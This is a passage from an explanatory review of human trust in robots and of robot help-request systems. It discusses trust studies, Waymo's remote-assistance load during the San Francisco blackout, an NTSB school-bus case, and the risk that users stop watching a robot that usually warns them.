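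Accounts of the study differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports a faster and larger drop for that version, while Drexel University reports a sharp drop for both. The researchers' own article, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors damaged trust and influence with or without expressiveness, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. It is therefore safer to conclude that errors reduced trust in both versions than that expressiveness made the loss larger.

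A robot's loss of influence can be a good thing, because people should follow a robot less often when it starts giving illogical advice. In George Mason University's article, de Visser similarly says that trust must be "calibrated rather than simply maximized".

The errors were also social, and always came in the last session, when the men may have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues report that an additional analysis with a balanced order weakly supported the same pattern. The study doesn't show how people react when an expressive robot makes a physical mistake, such as dropping a bowl. People can recognize hesitation in a robot arm's movements, but they might react differently to an arm that looks confident and then fails than to a talking humanoid that interrupts them.

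### Scripted failures and real ones

None of these four experiments used a learned policy to control a robot's arm.

| Study | What controlled the robot | Failures | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Preprogrammed movements, with an experimenter in another room | Scripted | Reported trust, perceived intelligence |
| Violette and colleagues | A person steering the arm, shown on video | Staged | Bets |
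| Reimann and colleagues | Speech recognition and GPT-4 | Real misunderstandings | Liking, reported trust, way of speaking |
| Topoglu and colleagues | A hidden operator with a script | Scripted | Reported trust, influence on choices, brain activity, oxytocin |

Heron and Lau (2026) note in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers rarely study how trust forms with fully autonomous robots. They ran an in-person pilot study with a social robot that had no hidden operator or scripted trust repair.

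Scripts let researchers compare how different people respond to the same failure. The staged failures are realistic, since VLAs also miss grasps, get stuck and carry out the wrong task, as Violette and colleagues point out. But a script makes the robot's signals unrealistically accurate. The robot in the puzzle study reported a problem only when one had occurred. A real failure detector, such as INSIGHT, misses some failures and raises false alarms. The puzzle study can't show how people would rate a robot that kept apologizing for mistakes it hadn't made.

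### When many robots ask at once

Every question takes some of a person's time, and some questions are pointless. In one restaurant visit, Reimann and colleagues' robot understood that a guest was asking it to be quick, but misheard the end of the sentence as "find 500". It asked the guest to clarify that part, and the guest had to repeat the request.

When a large fleet of robots can ask for help, people must be on duty to answer. For example, a Waymo robotaxi that is unsure can send a question to remote staff, who give it information or advice while it keeps control of its steering and brakes. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, so the system works only if few cars need help at once.

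On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests started rising far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

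If each request took 30 seconds and all 70 staff were available, they could answer 140 requests a minute. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. Staff could keep up if each car sent a request every ten minutes (83 a minute in total), but if each sent one every three minutes (276 a minute), the queue would grow until the cars stopped sending requests.

The wait also affects whether asking is worthwhile. In the earlier example of the dropped bowl, asking saved time if the chance of a drop exceeded about 8%. If the robot first had to wait a minute for a free helper, asking would save time only if that chance exceeded 58%. A car may still be right to wait, because a crash is far worse than a broken bowl, but it needs a safe place to wait.

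Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit intersections that day. It says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was adjusting them for its current scale. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests sets off an internal alert.

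Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says that not all of these stops involved unlit traffic lights, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases.

The stopped cars also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way, and a public transit vehicle that was delayed 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, much of it on hold. The backlog of questions can't explain every case, because one car was already in the way of firefighters at about 2:20 p.m., well before requests surged.

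Outsiders can't easily tell how much help driverless cars need on an ordinary day. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff assist their vehicles, and all seven declined to say. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate an intervention rate or judge whether a company has enough remote staff.

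A company whose remote staff take over home robots could face a similar surge, for example after a faulty software update. A stuck home robot is less likely to block an ambulance, but it might be holding a pan over a hot stove.

### Wrong answers

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which a person answered incorrectly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without a passenger stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car illegally passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

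The car had stopped correctly and asked a clear question at the right time, so the request would count as a success on most measures of a help trigger, but the agent's answer made the outcome worse. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent got it wrong. The cause may have been carelessness, a poor view of the bus or something else.

All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its system can reject a suggestion if it determines that doing so is appropriate, but the system did not reject the suggestion in this case.

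A robot could treat an answer as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose a car is 70% sure that a bus has its signals on, and that staff answer 5% of such questions wrongly. After a "no", the probability that the signals are on is:

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 11%

That is too high to drive past children. If a second person independently answered "no", it would fall to 0.6%. Asking twice doubles the work, so a robot should probably ask twice only when a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone. The calculation needs a calibrated estimate from the car, and it is wrong if both people see the same misleading image.

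### When silence seems reassuring

A robot that usually asks for help may lead its user to stop watching. In the example at the start, the user of the silent robot watched closely and prevented 14 of 20 failures. If that user switches to a robot that warns before 16 of the 20 failures, and no longer watches between warnings, the number of dropped bowls falls from six to four.

Suppose they move to a new kitchen, where the detector recognizes only nine of the 20 failures. The user loses 11 bowls, nearly twice as many as with the robot that never warned them. This is a realistic concern, since INSIGHT's classifier also missed far more of the steps that needed help when the researchers changed the objects or their positions. The user couldn't notice the change until the bowls started breaking, because the robot gives no warning before a safe grasp or a failure it doesn't detect.

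The experiments on trust were too short to reveal such a habit. People saw three failures in the puzzle study and three videos in the betting study, and the restaurant study covered three visits. A developer could tell users in advance how many failures the robot is likely to miss. The restaurant study suggests that this might change how people behave at first, but it does not show whether they would still be watching the robot after a month of well-timed warnings.
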